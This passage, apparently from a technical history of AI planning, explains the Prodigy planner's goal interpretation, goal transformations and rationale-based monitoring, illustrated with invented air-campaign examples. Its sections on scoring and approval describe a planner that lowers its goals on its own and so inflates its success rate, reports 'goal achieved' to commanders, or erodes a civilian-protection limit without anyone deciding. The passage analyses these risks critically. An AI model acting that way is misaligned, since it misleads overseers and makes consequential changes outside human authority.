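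They also thought the display had to show the planning process as well as the plan. In the radar unit's plan, for example, plane-2 first flies from the depot to the home airfield. A user who sees only FLY, LOAD, FLY, UNLOAD might delete the first flight to save time. If the display connects that flight to LOAD, the user can see that the radar unit would have no aircraft without it.

The display should also show how goals were translated. If a user asks for an airlift and Prodigy plans for `(unit-at battery forward)`, seeing the translation lets the user object before the program sends the battery by road. Without it, the user may not notice that the plan achieves the wrong goal.

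Prodigy had a graphical interface that, according to a description of it, let people build a domain and watch an animation of the planning process. The developers also extended it for planning by analogy. They made it modular, so it worked without changes to the planner's code. The animation is clearly useful for debugging a domain, but a deployment officer would have to learn what a binding is to follow it, and might not want to watch a program select bindings and backtrack.

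In *Mixed-Initiative Goal Manipulation*, Cox and Zhang (2007) compared an interface based on search with one that hid the search and let people adjust goals and assign resources to them. Many users did better with the second. The result came from a different system ten years after the ForMAT work, but it suggests that making the search visible was not enough.

### Interpreting a goal and changing it

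Suppose Prodigy replaces the goal "an air-defence unit at the forward airfield" with "the battery at the forward airfield". Prodigy is interpreting the user's goal by choosing a unit where the user left the choice open. Nothing in the world has changed, and the original goal is satisfied if the battery arrives.

Suppose the user asked for the battery itself, and a commander then assigns it to another operation. In a goal transformation, the planner could move up the same hierarchy, from the battery to air-defence units in general, and send a different unit. The new unit may serve the purpose equally well, but the user's original goal is still unmet.

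If the battery is at the forward airfield, an air-defence unit is there, but an air-defence unit can be there without the battery. In the first case the planner moves to a more demanding goal, so achieving it guarantees what the user asked for, and the user has already permitted the change by leaving the choice open. In the second case the planner moves to a less demanding goal and loses that guarantee, so someone has to decide whether another unit is acceptable.

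The two papers from 1997 dealt with interpretation, which made it possible for Prodigy to plan for goals as people stated them. Interpreting a goal differs from deciding that it should change, but the two are easy to confuse because both use a hierarchy of specific and general goals. *Goal Transformations in Continuous Planning* (Cox and Veloso, 1998) dealt with changing goals, particularly when the resources available to the planner change. *Goal Operations for Cognitive Systems* (Cox, Dannenhauer and Kondrakunta, 2017) describes this idea as a strategy for replanning when the environment changes, by shifting goals along a hierarchy of this kind and through other goal spaces.

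A well-interpreted abstract goal can remove some of the need for a transformation. If the runway at the forward airfield closes, Prodigy will report failure to a user who asked for the battery to be at `forward`, but it may find a new plan for a user who asked for any airfield near the front, because it can choose another value for the variable and search again. The second user has approved the alternative in advance. However, a planner that interprets goals faithfully cannot go beyond the alternatives that the original goal allows.

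## How Prodigy changed air-campaign goals

Cox and Veloso presented their work on goal transformations at a 1998 symposium on distributed continual planning. When the world changed, their extended planner could automatically select a goal transformation and then solve the transformed problem completely.

Other researchers tended to describe the response to change as replanning. *A Survey of Research in Distributed, Continual Planning* (desJardins, Durfee and colleagues, 1999) describes systems that interleave planning with execution and may have to replan when the situation changes or an action fails. A planner that replans keeps its goal and looks for another way to reach it. This works if plane-1 breaks down and plane-2 can carry the missile battery, but not if the goal itself is out of reach, as when the forward airfield's runway closes.

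### The vocabulary of goal changes

In their abstract, Cox and Veloso mention a detailed taxonomy of goal transformations and report implementing several, but they don't name any. The names used here come from Cox's later accounts, in which he describes a transformation as a movement through a space of possible goals. He credits the 1998 paper with the idea but doesn't say which names date from then, so some may be newer.

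The table applies the names to invented air-campaign goals.

| Transformation | Goal before | Goal after |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | `(destroyed bridge)` | `(unusable bridge)` |
| Specialization | `(unusable bridge)` | `(destroyed bridge)` |
| Abstraction | `(patrolling f15-squadron border)` | `(patrolling fighter-squadron border)` |
| Concretion | `(patrolling fighter-squadron border)` | `(patrolling f15-squadron border)` |
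| Erosion | `(out-of-action power-station 30-days)` | `(out-of-action power-station 10-days)` |
| Escalation | `(out-of-action power-station 30-days)` | `(out-of-action power-station 60-days)` |
| Substitution | `(not (or (open runway-1) (open runway-2)))` | `(and (not (open runway-1)) (not (open runway-2)))` |
| Insertion | `(down bridge)` | `(down bridge)` and `(silent missile-site)` |
| Retraction | `(down bridge)` and `(silent missile-site)` | `(down bridge)` |
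| Identity | `(down bridge)` | `(down bridge)` |

Generalization moves a goal's predicate up a hierarchy, and specialization moves it down. For example, `unusable` sits above `destroyed` because destroying a bridge is one way to make it unusable. Abstraction and concretion move a goal's argument up and down in the same way. The two pairs are easy to confuse because "abstract" and "general" mean nearly the same in ordinary English. When a planner accepts any air-defence unit in place of a specific missile battery, the change is an abstraction because it applies to an argument.

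Erosion and escalation move a value along an ordered scale, either a list of levels (such as light, moderate and severe damage) or a range of numbers. Erosion makes a goal less demanding, which can mean raising a number. For example, a planner erodes the goal of holding the enemy to 20 sorties a day by raising the limit to 40. Whoever defines the scale therefore has to specify which end is more demanding.

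Substitution replaces a goal with an equivalent one. The example in the table relies on a law of logic, by which "it is not the case that either runway is open" means the same as "runway 1 is not open and runway 2 is not open". The second version can be useful because it gives the planner two separate conditions to work on. Other substitutions rely on knowledge of the domain. A planner might replace the goal of closing an airbase's runways with that of destroying its fuel, because either would keep the aircraft on the ground, but the two goals are not equivalent if the enemy can bring in fuel by road.

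Insertion and retraction change the planner's set of goals without altering any individual goal. Prodigy already does something like insertion when it turns an unmet precondition into a subgoal, and Cox later classified this as insertion. However, a subgoal only serves a goal the planner already has, while an inserted goal can be independent of the existing ones. Identity leaves a goal unchanged, and naming it as a transformation lets the planner include making no change among its options.

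Cox also lists movement between a whole and its parts but doesn't name it. A planner could make such a move by closing one section of a railway instead of the entire line.

Generalization, abstraction, erosion and retraction make the goal less demanding, so achieving the new goal no longer guarantees the old one. Specialization, concretion, escalation and insertion make the goal more demanding, so achieving the new goal also achieves the old one, if the planner can find a plan.

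Cox later widened the term "goal transformation" to cover operations such as forming a new goal or handing one to another agent. The 1998 claim covers only a planner that changes its goals in response to changes in the world, and only the several transformations that Cox and Veloso implemented. The full list includes other transformations that such a planner could perform but Prodigy did not.

### What sets off a change

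Cox later wrote that a planner should change its goal when it detects a change in the world while planning or carrying out a plan, or when it lacks the resources to solve the problem. These two situations often occur together, but they give the planner different information.

If a flight of aircraft leaves for another operation and the planner is notified immediately, it can identify the missing resource and check which goals depended on it. Without that notice, the only sign of the loss is that the planner's search fails. Around the time of this work, Veloso and her colleagues were working on monitors that detect such changes.

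Prodigy can fail for reasons other than a lack of resources. It also fails on a badly worded goal such as `(airlift battery forward)`, and it might fail because someone forgot to describe an airfield or because it reached a time limit. A planner that weakened its goal after every failure could give up on the forward airfield when the only problem was the wording. Before weakening a goal, it needs some evidence that a lack of resources caused the failure.

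The simplest way to detect a shortage is to compare the resources a goal requires with those available. This is easy when each target needs one flight and each flight can attack one target. It is harder if an aircraft can fly twice in a day or one attack can serve two goals, because the planner may then have to do much of the planning before it can detect a shortage.

A planner can also have plenty of aircraft but lack a needed capability, such as when none of them can carry a bomb heavy enough for the target. *A Distributed Planning Approach Using Multiagent Goal Transformations* (2003) describes preliminary research on cooperating planning agents with different capabilities, which change their goals to adjust for a lack of resources, capabilities, or both. Changing goals also helps coordinate the agents. A single planner like Prodigy can't pass the difficult part to another agent, so it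 has to find a goal within its own abilities.

### An illustration with four bridges

The following example is an illustration and not Cox and Veloso's own. An enemy force depends on supplies from the other side of a river. Four bridges cross it, with these capacities:

| Bridge | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|
| Highway | 500 |
| Mill | 200 |
| Town | 200 |
| Farm | 100 |

The planner's goal is `(bridges-down river 4)`, which is true when at least four bridges are down. The planner has one operator, STRIKE, which needs a ready flight. STRIKE brings down one bridge and uses up the flight for the day. The planner starts with four flights, so it plans four strikes. Then a commander assigns one of the flights to another operation.

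With a fixed goal, Prodigy would plan strikes on three of the four bridges, find no flight for the last one, and backtrack. It has 12 options for the first strike (four bridges and three flights), six for the second and two for the third. That gives 12 × 6 × 2 = 144 sequences, all of which leave one bridge standing. An exhaustive search would try all of them before establishing that three flights are too few for four bridges.

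A planner with goal transformations can compare the numbers before it searches:

1. The goal requires four strikes, and three flights are ready. The shortage is one flight.
2. The goal contains a number on an ordered scale, so erosion is possible.
3. One step down the scale gives `(bridges-down river 3)`.
4. This requires three strikes, so the shortage has gone.
5. The planner solves the new problem in the usual way, for example by striking the highway, mill and town bridges.

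The last step matches Cox and Veloso's claim that the extended planner could completely solve the transformed problem. The result is a finished plan for a weaker goal. If the planner had stopped after three strikes without changing the goal, its plan would be unfinished, even though the aircraft might do exactly the same things.

Erosion isn't the only possibility here. Suppose that the roads from the mill and town bridges meet at a junction, and that one strike on the junction would stop traffic from both. The planner then has at least these options:

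| Transformation | New goal | Flights needed | Capacity left, vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | All four bridges down | 4 | 0, once another flight is ready |
| Erosion | Any three bridges down | 3 | 100 to 500 |
| Retraction | Highway, mill and town bridges down | 3 | 100 |
| Substitution | Highway and farm bridges down, junction blocked | 3 | 0 |
| Insertion | All four bridges down, and a reserve flight brought in | 4 | 0 |

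Erosion and retraction both leave one of the four bridges standing, but the planner chooses that bridge at different stages. After erosion, it can strike any three bridges, so it could achieve its goal while sparing the highway bridge, which has half of the total capacity. Retraction requires a separate goal for each bridge, and the planner chooses which bridge to spare when it removes one of those goals. The form of the original goal therefore partly determines which transformations are available and what can go wrong with them.

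Substitution looks best in the table because it closes all four routes with three flights, but the table doesn't show how long the routes stay closed. Blocking the junction is equivalent to destroying the two bridges only until the enemy clears it. If enemy engineers can clear the junction in a day but would need a month to rebuild a bridge, substitution suits an operation that ends by evening but is a poor choice for one that lasts several weeks.

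The identity transformation, which leaves the goal unchanged, may also be the right choice. If the missing flight will be back tomorrow and nobody needs the river closed before then, the planner should wait.

### Choosing among several transformations

According to Cox and Veloso, the program automatically selects transformations appropriate to the change. Their abstract doesn't give the rule for choosing between two transformations that would both work. Cox later described a general procedure for this, but the 1998 program may not have used it.

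In this later version, a goal transformation resembles a planning operator. It has a name, the goal it applies to, some preconditions and a result. Generalization can turn the goal *p*(*x*, *y*) into *p*′(*x*, *y*) under these conditions:

- *p* belongs to the hierarchy of predicates, and *x* and *y* are objects of the right type;
- *p* has a parent *p*′, and *p*′ is not the empty category at the top of the hierarchy;
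- the resources for the present goal are too limited.

The second condition prevents a planner from generalizing a goal so far that it has no content. Specialization has matching conditions, except that it needs a more specific predicate below *p* and surplus resources.

The planner goes through its list of transformations and keeps each one whose preconditions are true in the current state *s*. It then applies them in sequence to the goal *g*:

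*g*′ = δₙ(… δ₂(δ₁(*g*)) …)

Here each δ is a transformation and *g*′ is the resulting goal. Sequences are useful because some changes take more than one step. If a battle moves from one town to the next, a planner with the goal of securing the first town centre can broaden the goal from that town to towns in general, then narrow it to the second town.

This procedure finds the possible transformations but doesn't rank them. In the bridge example, the shortage of one flight could satisfy the preconditions of erosion, retraction and substitution at once. The planner tests each against the original situation, so it might apply all three when one would be enough. To prevent this, someone has to write preconditions that exclude each other, or the planner has to check again for a shortage after every change.

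The smallest change to a goal is hard to define, even though preferring it is an obvious way to rank the options and Cox later argued that a planner should alter its goal minimally. A small change can also lose a lot of military value. Moving from four bridges to three is a single step on the scale. Replacing two bridges with a junction changes the predicate, the arguments and the number of targets, so it looks like a much larger change, but it comes closer to stopping the traffic.

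The planner could instead rank the options by their effect, such as the remaining capacity of the river crossings. This gives sensible answers in the example because someone has already decided that capacity is what matters. The goal `(bridges-down river 4)` doesn't include that information. Prodigy's plan rationale connects each action, such as striking the highway bridge, to a goal. But it doesn't record why the user entered that goal.

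The strategies-to-tasks chain could supply the missing reason. If the planner also had the objective above the bridge goal, such as cutting supplies to the enemy force, it could check whether each weaker goal would serve that objective. But it would need rules linking traffic to supplies and supplies to fighting strength. SRI's team had not been able to encode enough military knowledge to judge the plans SOCAP produced, and judging a change of goal requires the same kind of knowledge.

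### Changing a goal during planning

A goal can change before planning starts, during the search, or after the first aircraft have taken off. Prodigy combines backward chaining with simulated execution, as Fink and Veloso describe, so it may have already applied some operators in its simulation while still working backwards towards others. A change to a top-level goal affects both the simulated execution and the backward chaining.

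Suppose Prodigy has applied strikes on the highway and mill bridges when the fourth flight becomes unavailable. If it erodes the goal to three bridges, both strikes are still useful, and it can continue from there by using its one remaining flight on a third bridge. A planner that weakens a goal can often keep the work it has done, because steps towards the stronger goal usually help with the weaker one.

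Substitution is less convenient because Prodigy has to backtrack. The best plan is now to strike the highway bridge, the farm bridge and the junction. This makes the strike on the mill bridge unnecessary, so Prodigy has to free the flight it used there. In a simulation, this takes only computing time.

If the two strikes have already taken place, the planner can't undo either of them. The one remaining flight can't stop traffic on both the town bridge and the farm bridge. An hour earlier, the substitution would have closed every route, but now it is no better than striking the town bridge. The planner's options can shrink during execution, which is a good reason to consider goal changes as soon as the resources change instead of waiting for the plan to fail.

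A simpler system would run the planner, wait for it to fail, change the goal and run the planner again. This would require almost no changes to Prodigy and would also work with other planners. But each attempt would start from scratch, and in the bridge example the first could involve 144 dead ends. Building the goal change into the planner avoids this waste, though the planner then needs information about resources, hierarchies and scales as well as actions. Cox and Veloso write of an "extended planner" that selects the transformations, which suggests that they put the ability inside the planner. Their abstract doesn't specify when during the search the planner changes goals.

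If the missing flight comes back, a planner that keeps only its current goal has four flights for three bridges. It can escalate the goal to four bridges, which restores the original plan, but it has no way to determine that it should stop there. With six flights, it might go on to add targets that nobody asked for.

Strengthening a goal when resources allow could do harm. For example, a commander may want a bridge to be unusable for three days because the friendly army will cross it on the fourth. A planner with spare aircraft could specialize `unusable` to `destroyed`, which would meet the literal request but leave the army no bridge to cross. Planners used to make this mistake when they worked from lists of targets. A planner can avoid some of these errors by storing the user's original goal and treating it as an upper limit when resources return.

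### The experiment

Cox and Veloso report "empirical results that demonstrate the effectiveness of our approach". The abstract gives no figures and doesn't describe the test problems, number of trials, comparison or measure of success. The claim is therefore weak evidence for anything beyond the fact that they ran the program and were satisfied with the results.

"Effectiveness" could mean that the extended planner solves more problems than the original, solves them in less time, or produces plans that achieve more of what the user wanted. A planner could improve on one of these measures without improving on the others. For example, it could solve far more problems simply because its goals had become easy.

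To separate them, an experimenter would give both planners the same problems and vary the resources. With enough aircraft, the two should perform equally well, and any difference would suggest that the extended planner was changing goals unnecessarily. The cases with a shortage are the interesting ones. The experimenter would have to record the original goal, the final goal and the final state of the world, and would need several kinds of shortage to find out whether the planner had chosen the right transformation or merely a possible one.

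The significance of the results would also depend on which transformations the test included. If the program could only erode numbers, good results would support using that operation in domains with numerical goals, but would provide little evidence about abstraction or substitution, which depend on different knowledge. Cox and Veloso refer to "several transformations," so the experiment cannot be treated as a test of the whole taxonomy.

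### Scoring a planner that lowers its goals

The bridge example shows that a success rate can be misleading when a planner is allowed to change its goal. Suppose there are five problems, identical except that the planner has zero, one, two, three or four flights. A planner with a fixed goal solves only the problem with four flights. A planner that can erode its goal down to a single bridge solves four of the five. If it can erode the goal to zero bridges, it solves all five, including the one in which it has no flights and does nothing.

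The rise from 20% to 100% is weak evidence of better planning, because even a planner with no aircraft fully satisfies its final goal, which requires only that at least zero bridges be down.

A measure that stays the same when the goal changes is more informative, so the next table shows the share of the river's total capacity that each planner removes, averaged over the five problems. The last column counts the problems in which the planner cuts the supply below 250 vehicles an hour, the minimum we assume the enemy force needs.

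| Planner | Problems "solved" | Capacity removed | Supply cut below 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal, no strikes after a failure | 1 of 5 | 20% | 1 of 5 |
| Fixed goal, uses its best partial plan | 1 of 5 | 62% | 2 of 5 |
| Erosion, worst choice of bridges | 4 of 5 | 38% | 1 of 5 |
| Erosion, best choice of bridges | 4 of 5 | 62% | 2 of 5 |
| Erosion, and the junction as a substitute | 4 of 5 | 68% | 3 of 5 |

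With erosion, the planner solves four problems whether it chooses the bridges well or badly, but the damage to the enemy's transport ranges from 38% to 62%. The worst version takes out the small bridges first and leaves the highway open until it has a flight for every bridge. It cuts the supply below the critical level only once, no more often than the planner that never changes its goal.

The comparison also depends heavily on the baseline. If a fixed-goal planner discards its whole plan when it can't reach the goal, erosion triples the amount of capacity removed in the best case. But a sensible staff that wanted four flights and had only three would still send the three. If the fixed-goal planner may return its best partial plan, it does exactly as much damage as the best version of erosion. The aircraft strike the same bridges, and the only difference is whether the program reports a failure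 or a success.

Substitution, by contrast, finds a plan that the fixed-goal planner couldn't have found by stopping early. The junction is not among the original targets, so no partial plan for the four bridges includes it. With two flights, the planner can strike the highway bridge and the junction and leave the enemy with just 100 vehicles an hour. Problems in which the changed goal leads to different actions therefore seem to make the strongest case for goal transformations, much stronger than problems in which the planner takes the same actions and lowers the standard afterwards.

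Planning successfully for a reduced goal can still be useful when the actions are the same as in a failed plan for the original goal. With a complete plan for three bridges, the staff know what they will get and other units can prepare for it, whereas a failed plan for four bridges leaves them to work this out. This benefit depends on the planner reporting the change. A report of "goal achieved" would be worse than a failure if the ground commander took it to mean that the river was closed.

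Backward chaining starts from a goal that matches an operator's effect, and "stop as much traffic as possible" doesn't match any. Replacing definite goals with a numerical score to maximise, such as the capacity removed, would therefore leave the planner unable to chain backward, although it would also remove the need to redefine success. In the extreme case, where the only available test is which of two finished plans is better, the planner has to generate plans and compare them.

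Goal transformations are a compromise between these approaches. The planner always has one definite goal, so it can search efficiently, but it can switch to another if it can't achieve the first. The hierarchies and scales roughly record which outcomes people would accept. They are much easier to write than a full set of preferences, but they rank three bridges below four without showing how much worse three is. In this example, the loss could be between 10% and 50% of the capacity.

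### Who approved the new goal

Cox and Veloso describe a planner that selects the transformation by itself. Their abstract doesn't mention a human user or any human review of the new goal. On this account, the program had the authority to change the goals it was working on.

The 1998 planner could change goals automatically, whereas in Cox and Veloso's work with ForMAT a year earlier, the user decided what to do with every suggestion. The planner could also make a more important decision, because eroding a goal changes the mission, while choosing a different battalion does not. However, it was a research planner, meant to show that automatic goal changes were possible. Nothing in Cox and Veloso's abstract suggests that anyone used it to plan a real campaign.

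People still determined which goals the planner could move to, because they defined the predicates, arranged them in hierarchies and put the values on a scale. For example, making `unusable` the parent of `destroyed` allows the planner to settle for making a bridge unusable when it can't destroy it.

But this approval comes long before the campaign, probably from a programmer, and it applies to every bridge. A commander might accept leaving most bridges merely unusable but insist on destroying one that the enemy is good at repairing. A general hierarchy doesn't contain that exception unless someone anticipated it.

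Campaign restrictions raise a more serious problem. In SRI's scenario, people reduced the protected distance around civilian centres from 5 km to 2 km for the second phase. If a programmer had encoded that distance as a numerical goal, the planner would treat it like any other value on a scale. The planner could then erode it from 5 km to 2 km if suitable targets were scarce, without anyone deciding that the risk to civilians was acceptable. Such a planner needs an explicit list of conditions that it must never change on its own.

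People outside the air component's staff also depend on its goals. The ground commander may have placed troops on the assumption that no enemy vehicles will cross the river. If an automatic planner settles for three bridges, it changes the conditions for that commander too, and it may have no link to the ground plan that depends on them. If the planner had to ask a person for approval, the air staff could tell the ground commander before the aircraft leave. Cox later worked on a system called GTrans in which users chose the goal changes themselves.

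## Watching for changes that affect a plan

In the bridge example, the planner knew at once that a commander had taken one of its four flights. Prodigy normally has no way to find this out while it is planning, because it reads a description of the world at the start and relies on it until it finishes the plan. It could therefore keep planning to use a flight that is no longer available.

Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998), in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, extended Prodigy to handle changes that happen during planning, which are likely because a large military operation can take days to plan. They proposed checking only the facts that had influenced the planner's decisions. Each check is a rationale-based monitor, which "fires" when the fact it covers changes. They thought that checking every fact in the state after every planning step would take too much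 computation. It could also make the planner keep revising the plan instead of finishing it.

### Using the reasons behind a plan

Planning programs recorded the reasons for their decisions long before 1998. *Rationale in planning* (Polyak and Tate, 1998) describes a 1975 program by Hayes that planned a journey for a robot pushing two boxes together. The program recorded which steps depended on which decisions. If the robot found a door locked, the program traced the blocked step to the decision behind it, discarded everything that depended on that decision, and planned a route through another room. Simple backtracking would have discarded all the later work, including steps unrelated to the door.

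*Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* describes another planner that used its plan rationale to recover from unexpected events during execution. Veloso and colleagues instead used plan rationale while Prodigy was still planning, to determine which facts to check.

Facts about the world influence Prodigy's choices. An operator whose preconditions are already true is usually a better choice than one that needs a lot of preparation. A control rule may prefer an aircraft that is at the same airfield as its cargo. Prodigy also doesn't plan for a precondition that already holds, so a step can be missing from the plan because a fact made it unnecessary.

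The missile battery's plan (LOAD, FLY, UNLOAD) has only four distinct preconditions, so Prodigy can ignore the positions of other units, even if the state includes thousands of them.

However, Prodigy must also monitor the alternatives it rejected. If it passed over twenty other aircraft because they were elsewhere, it has to monitor all twenty, since any that flies to the home airfield may become the better choice. The saving shrinks as the number of alternatives grows. Veloso and colleagues report that sensing did not add significant overhead in their simple tests, but they recognised that it might with a large set of monitors, and they were working on ways to prioritise them.

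Prodigy monitors only the immediate preconditions of a rejected operator, because it never planned how to achieve them. Suppose it rejected a road move because the nearest truck was 500 km away. A monitor fires if the truck arrives at the home airfield. If the truck only gets as far as a town 10 km away, no monitor fires because the precondition is still false, even though the road move is now much easier.

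### Types of monitor

Veloso and colleagues distinguish three types of monitor by the kind of condition they check. A subgoal monitor checks a precondition that the planner could make true through its own actions. For example, it could check that plane-1 is still at the home airfield. If the plane has left, Prodigy can plan a flight to bring it back.

A usability-condition monitor checks a precondition outside the planner's control. In one of the paper's examples, a helicopter can land in a city only if the weather there is clear. No operator can remove fog, so if fog reaches Pittsburgh, the planner has to find an alternative to landing there.

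When a precondition applies to every object of some kind, Prodigy creates a quantified-condition monitor to check which objects belong to that set. In the air-campaign domain that Veloso and colleagues used, the operator for making a river impassable requires destroying every crossing that enables troop movements. Prodigy turns this requirement into a list of subgoals, one for each known crossing, so the list is out of date if someone discovers another crossing.

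Each type of monitor can be plan-based or alternative-based. A plan-based monitor checks a condition that supports the current plan, while an alternative-based monitor checks a condition that counted against an option the planner rejected. The table shows which changes matter in each case and the responses Veloso and colleagues associate with them. Some examples are theirs, and others extend the missile-battery domain.

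| Class | Type | Change | Possible responses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-based | Subgoal | True to false | Add, jump | Plane-1 leaves the home airfield before loading |
| Plan-based | Subgoal | False to true | Cut | Ground crew have already put the battery in plane-1 |
| Plan-based | Usability | True to false | Jump | Fog reaches Pittsburgh |
| Plan-based | Quantified | Set grows | Add, jump | A scout finds another river crossing |
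| Plan-based | Quantified | Set shrinks | Cut | A flood destroys one of the crossings |
| Alternative-based | Subgoal | False to true | Jump | A rejected aircraft arrives at the home airfield |
| Alternative-based | Usability | False to true | Jump | The weather clears in Washington, the preferred landing place |
| Alternative-based | Quantified | Set shrinks | Jump | An alternative required moving every truck on a loading dock, and the dock is now empty |

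The table has no row for an alternative that gets worse. Prodigy has already rejected it, so the change gives no reason to alter the current plan.

### Adding, cutting and jumping

Veloso and colleagues call the three responses "plan transformations". Prodigy adds to a plan by putting a new condition on its list of things to achieve when a fact it relied on becomes false or a set gains a member. It cuts from a plan by removing the steps for a condition that has become true without them, but it must first make sure those steps serve no other purpose. It jumps by returning to an earlier decision and taking a different option.

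Prodigy checks for changes at the end of each planning cycle, or after every *n* cycles if the user prefers. It receives them as facts in its own notation. A pilot's report of a new bridge would therefore have to be translated into a predicate first, and the 1998 work doesn't cover that step. SIPE's developers also assumed that changes would arrive already translated, and acknowledged that this avoided a difficult problem.

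One report can trigger several monitors that suggest conflicting changes to the plan. Suppose plane-1 takes off early and lands at the forward airfield without the battery. Plane-1 is now where FLY was meant to take it, which suggests cutting FLY. But LOAD needs plane-1 at home, which suggests adding a return flight. If Prodigy makes both changes, it brings plane-1 home and has no step for sending it forward again. Prodigy recomputes its unmet goals on every cycle, so it would later restore the flight it had cut.

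Veloso and colleagues planned a separate stage of deliberation, in which the planner decides whether a change is worth acting on. They had not yet developed it, so their work covers only how to create monitors and how to change the plan. This stage matters because some changes don't last. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* raises this objection to the general practice of replanning as soon as a future step appears to be blocked. A traffic jam now hardly matters to a driver who won't reach that road for several hours. The paper also criticises the practice for ignoring the resources that monitoring uses. It cites Veloso's monitors, but as an example of looking for chances to build better plans.

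### A report reopens a rejected option

Suppose the missile battery is at the home airfield with plane-1. Prodigy also has the DRIVE operator for road moves, but mines block the road and no operator can remove them. A clear road is therefore a usability condition. The case then runs as follows:

1. Prodigy looks for operators that can achieve `(unit-at battery forward)` and finds UNLOAD and DRIVE.
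2. DRIVE requires `(road-clear home forward)`, which is false. Prodigy rejects DRIVE, selects UNLOAD, and creates an alternative-based usability monitor for the road. The monitor is linked to the point in the search where DRIVE was an option.
3. Prodigy continues with the airlift and applies LOAD in its simulation.
4. Engineers report that they have cleared the mines, and the new fact enters Prodigy's state. At the end of the planning cycle the monitor fires and suggests a jump.
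5. Prodigy creates a control rule that selects the rejected DRIVE option. The rule works only once, so it can't keep pulling the search back to the same place.
6. The search returns to the earlier point, where the battery is still at the home airfield. Both preconditions of DRIVE now hold, so Prodigy applies it and the goal is true.

The plan has shrunk from three steps to one. Without the monitor, Prodigy would have finished planning the airlift, and that plan would still have worked. The report was a chance to shorten the plan, and a planner that monitored only its current plan would have missed it.

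The shorter plan may not be the better one. Veloso and colleagues weighted all actions equally, so a two-day drive and a two-hour flight each count as one step. A staff that needed the battery by evening would want Prodigy to keep the airlift. Even a staff that preferred the road might already have promised the battery's crew a flight. Deliberation would have to account for such deadlines and promises.

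### How well the monitors worked

Veloso and colleagues tested alternative-based subgoal monitors in an artificial domain where they could control plan length. The goal is *g*₁. The operator O₁(*x*) achieves it but requires *g*₂ and *a*(*x*), where *x* is one of *k* interchangeable objects. O₂(*x*) achieves *g*₂ but requires *g*₃ and *a*(*x*), and so on down to a final operator with no preconditions. Another operator can make *a*(*x*) true for any object. At the start, *a*(*x*) is true only for *x*₁.

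With *n* = 3, the plan is O₄, O₃(*x*₁), O₂(*x*₁), O₁(*x*₁). If *g*₂ and *a*(*x*₂) both become true during planning, O₁(*x*₂) alone is enough. In the experiment, *k* was 2 and *n* ranged from 1 to 30, so the longest plan had 31 steps. Veloso and colleagues changed the two facts after 0, 10 or 20 planning steps and measured the total planning time.

Planning time increased with *n* when the world didn't change. When the world did change, Prodigy used its monitors to find a plan sooner, and earlier changes saved more time. The paper gives the times only as curves on a graph. It is not surprising that Prodigy finished sooner, since the change leaves only one step to plan.

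The experiment also doesn't isolate the value of monitoring alternatives. Because *a*(*x*₁) was true from the beginning and no operator deletes it, O₁(*x*₁) also reaches the goal in one step as soon as *g*₂ becomes true. Prodigy could have kept its original choice of object and cut the rest of the plan. An experiment that showed the benefit of a jump would need a change that helps only the rejected option, as the cleared road does.

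In a second experiment, Veloso and colleagues removed the operator that achieves *a*(*x*), which turned *a*(*x*) into a usability condition. Both objects satisfied it at the start, and *a*(*x*₁) became false during planning. Prodigy produced faulty plans without monitoring and correct ones with it. All the plans had the same length, so monitoring improved correctness rather than speed.

They also tried quantified-condition monitors in several domains, including air campaigns. When a new river crossing appeared during planning, Prodigy added a subgoal to destroy it. When a crossing became disabled, Prodigy cut the planning it had done for that crossing. They report no trial counts or times for these cases, so the cases are best read as demonstrations that the mechanism worked.

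Nearly twenty years later, Dannenhauer and Cox (2017), in *Rationale-Based Visual Planning Monitors for Cognitive Systems*, rebuilt the monitors in SHOP, a planner that breaks large tasks into smaller ones. They connected it to a vision system so that the plan determined what the agent looked for. They created monitors for the preconditions of steps in the current plan, but not for rejected alternatives.

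Their test is a clear example of a cut. A simulated agent has to put block A on block B, but block A is on fire. The extinguisher is inside another block at the bottom of a tower, so the agent must first take the tower apart. Then the fire goes out by itself, and the agent only needs to pick up block A and stack it.

Dannenhauer and Cox varied the height of the tower from 10 to 100 blocks and put the fire out after 10, 70, 100 or 200 planning steps. When the fire went out after 10 steps, planning took 20 steps at every height. When it kept burning, the number of steps increased with the height of the tower. Putting the fire out later saved less planning, as in the 1998 experiment.

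The 1998 and 2017 experiments show the value of noticing a change, but neither compared selective monitoring with watching everything, so they don't measure how much work a planner avoids by ignoring irrelevant facts. The 1998 tests compared Prodigy with and without monitors, and Dannenhauer and Cox left the question of how planning helps vision to future work. Checking a few relevant facts quite plausibly takes less work than checking thousands.

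### Changing the plan and changing the goal

In the river domain, Prodigy's top-level goal is to make the river impassable. Adding or cutting a crossing changes the work needed to reach that goal, and a jump changes the method, but the goal stays the same.

When Prodigy loses a flight in the bridge example, a usability monitor fires, because no operator can make a flight ready. The monitor prompts Prodigy to consider a jump, but Prodigy finds no replacement and reports failure. Although the monitor detects the problem early, Prodigy would still need one of Cox and Veloso's goal transformations to reduce its goal to three bridges. Veloso and colleagues mention that they were also investigating these transformations as a refinement of adding, cutting and jumping.

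Cox later pointed out that the two kinds of change overlap, because when a monitor leads the planner to cut part of its plan, this is equivalent to retracting a goal. For example, if a flood destroys the mill bridge, Prodigy no longer needs the subgoal of destroying it. Removing that subgoal from the set it is working on fits the definition of retraction.

However, this retraction has a different effect from one the planner makes because it is short of aircraft. After the flood, the mill bridge is down and the river can still become impassable. If the planner drops the goal of destroying the bridge because it lacks aircraft, the bridge stays open and the enemy can use it. A commander would have little reason to review the first change if the flood report is correct, but might well object to the second. If the planner recorded both only as "goal retracted", the record would not show which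 had happened.

A plan monitor can also miss a good reason to drop a top-level goal. If the enemy force that depends on the river crossings withdraws, the bridges are still standing and the flights are still ready, so no precondition has changed and Prodigy continues to plan the strikes. To detect such a change, an agent has to monitor the reason for the goal as well as the reasons for the plan. Dannenhauer and Cox later applied rationale-based monitoring to an agent's planner and to the system that interprets what the agent perceives, so that the agent could respond to changes affecting its goals.

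## Other air-campaign planners: INSPECT, the Strategy Development Assistant and CPEF

Prodigy was one of several programs that worked with air-campaign objectives in the second half of the 1990s. The Information Sciences Institute (ISI) at the University of Southern California built INSPECT, which looked for flaws in plans people had written, and the Strategy Development Assistant, which suggested ways to break an objective into parts. SRI, which also developed SOCAP, built the Continuous Planning and Execution Framework (CPEF), which generated an air-superiority plan and repaired it as the situation changed. DARPA funded much of this work through a programme called JFACC, after the joint force air component commander.

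In all three systems, the objective the user set stayed in place unless a person changed it. The systems differed in how much the software could do with the objectives below it.

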